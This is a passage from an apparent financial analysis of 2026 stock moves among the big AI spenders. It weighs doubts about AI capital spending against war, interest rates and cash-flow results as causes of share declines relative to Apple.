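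Apple again did better than the big AI spenders. By late July it had gained 23% in 2026, while Amazon was flat, Meta was down 9.8% and Microsoft was down 21%. Apple also fell the least of the Magnificent Seven during the July selloff, according to Hedgeweek. A general fear of war after fighting between the United States and Iran resumed that month would not easily explain why investors would sell Alphabet and buy Apple.

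The causes were more mixed on 30 October, when the Nasdaq fell 2.9% and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Four of the five biggest AI spenders, including SpaceX, had just reported negative free cash flow for the third quarter. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also lists Intel's poor sales forecast among the causes. Intel sells chips and is not a hyperscaler, so its forecast is a separate reason for part of the fall.

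Interest rates may also have contributed to the fall. In September and October, 31–33% of fund managers named a disorderly rise in bond yields as the biggest tail risk, more than named an AI bubble, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). An AI bubble did not become the most common answer again until November.

Changes in spending plans do not explain why shares rose in some periods and fell in others. Guidance rose between March and late April, rose again at Alphabet in July, and was almost the same at the end of October as six months earlier. How the companies paid for the spending differed more clearly between the rallies and the falls. In the first months of the rally, investors saw growing sales and expected the cash shortage to be manageable. In July and October, the results showed that cash from operations no longer covered the spending.

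Even negative free cash flow did not cause a lasting fall. In August, weeks after Alphabet's shortfall, managers were a net 56% overweight in shares and held 3.5% of their portfolios in cash (Jones, 2026, *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*). Cash shortages probably lowered share prices more when investors had already bought heavily and there was another disappointment at the same time, such as slower search growth or Intel's forecast.

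In November, managers also worried that the spending would stop. More than half expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) mentions fears that investment in data centers would slow after the American midterm elections. A cut could help Amazon's shares by saving cash, but it would hurt Nvidia's by reducing orders. "Worries about AI spending" therefore include fears with opposite consequences for chip buyers and sellers.

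### What the evidence supports

A rough estimate of the effect of AI-related doubts is each share's loss before the war minus Apple's loss over roughly the same months, about 3%. This gives about 70% of Microsoft's total loss to 27 March, 57% of Nvidia's and 38% of Meta's. These percentages still include company-specific problems, such as the threat to Microsoft's software and Nvidia's uncertain sales in China, so doubts about the return on AI spending probably explain less. Those doubts could explain more only if they also caused a large part of the losses in March.

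The evidence indicates that doubts about AI spending were a major cause of the group's overall fall before 28 February, and probably the largest cause that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia shared. The war and the changed outlook for interest rates probably caused most of the further decline in March, except at Meta, where the verdicts mattered more.

The evidence that the $650 billion of planned spending dragged down share prices is much weaker for Alphabet and Amazon, which have the largest budgets, than for Microsoft and Meta. Alphabet's shares peaked only in February, after most of Microsoft's fall, and by late March Alphabet and Amazon had each lost just three percentage points more than Apple in 2026. Investors did sell Amazon's shares in early February because of its budget.
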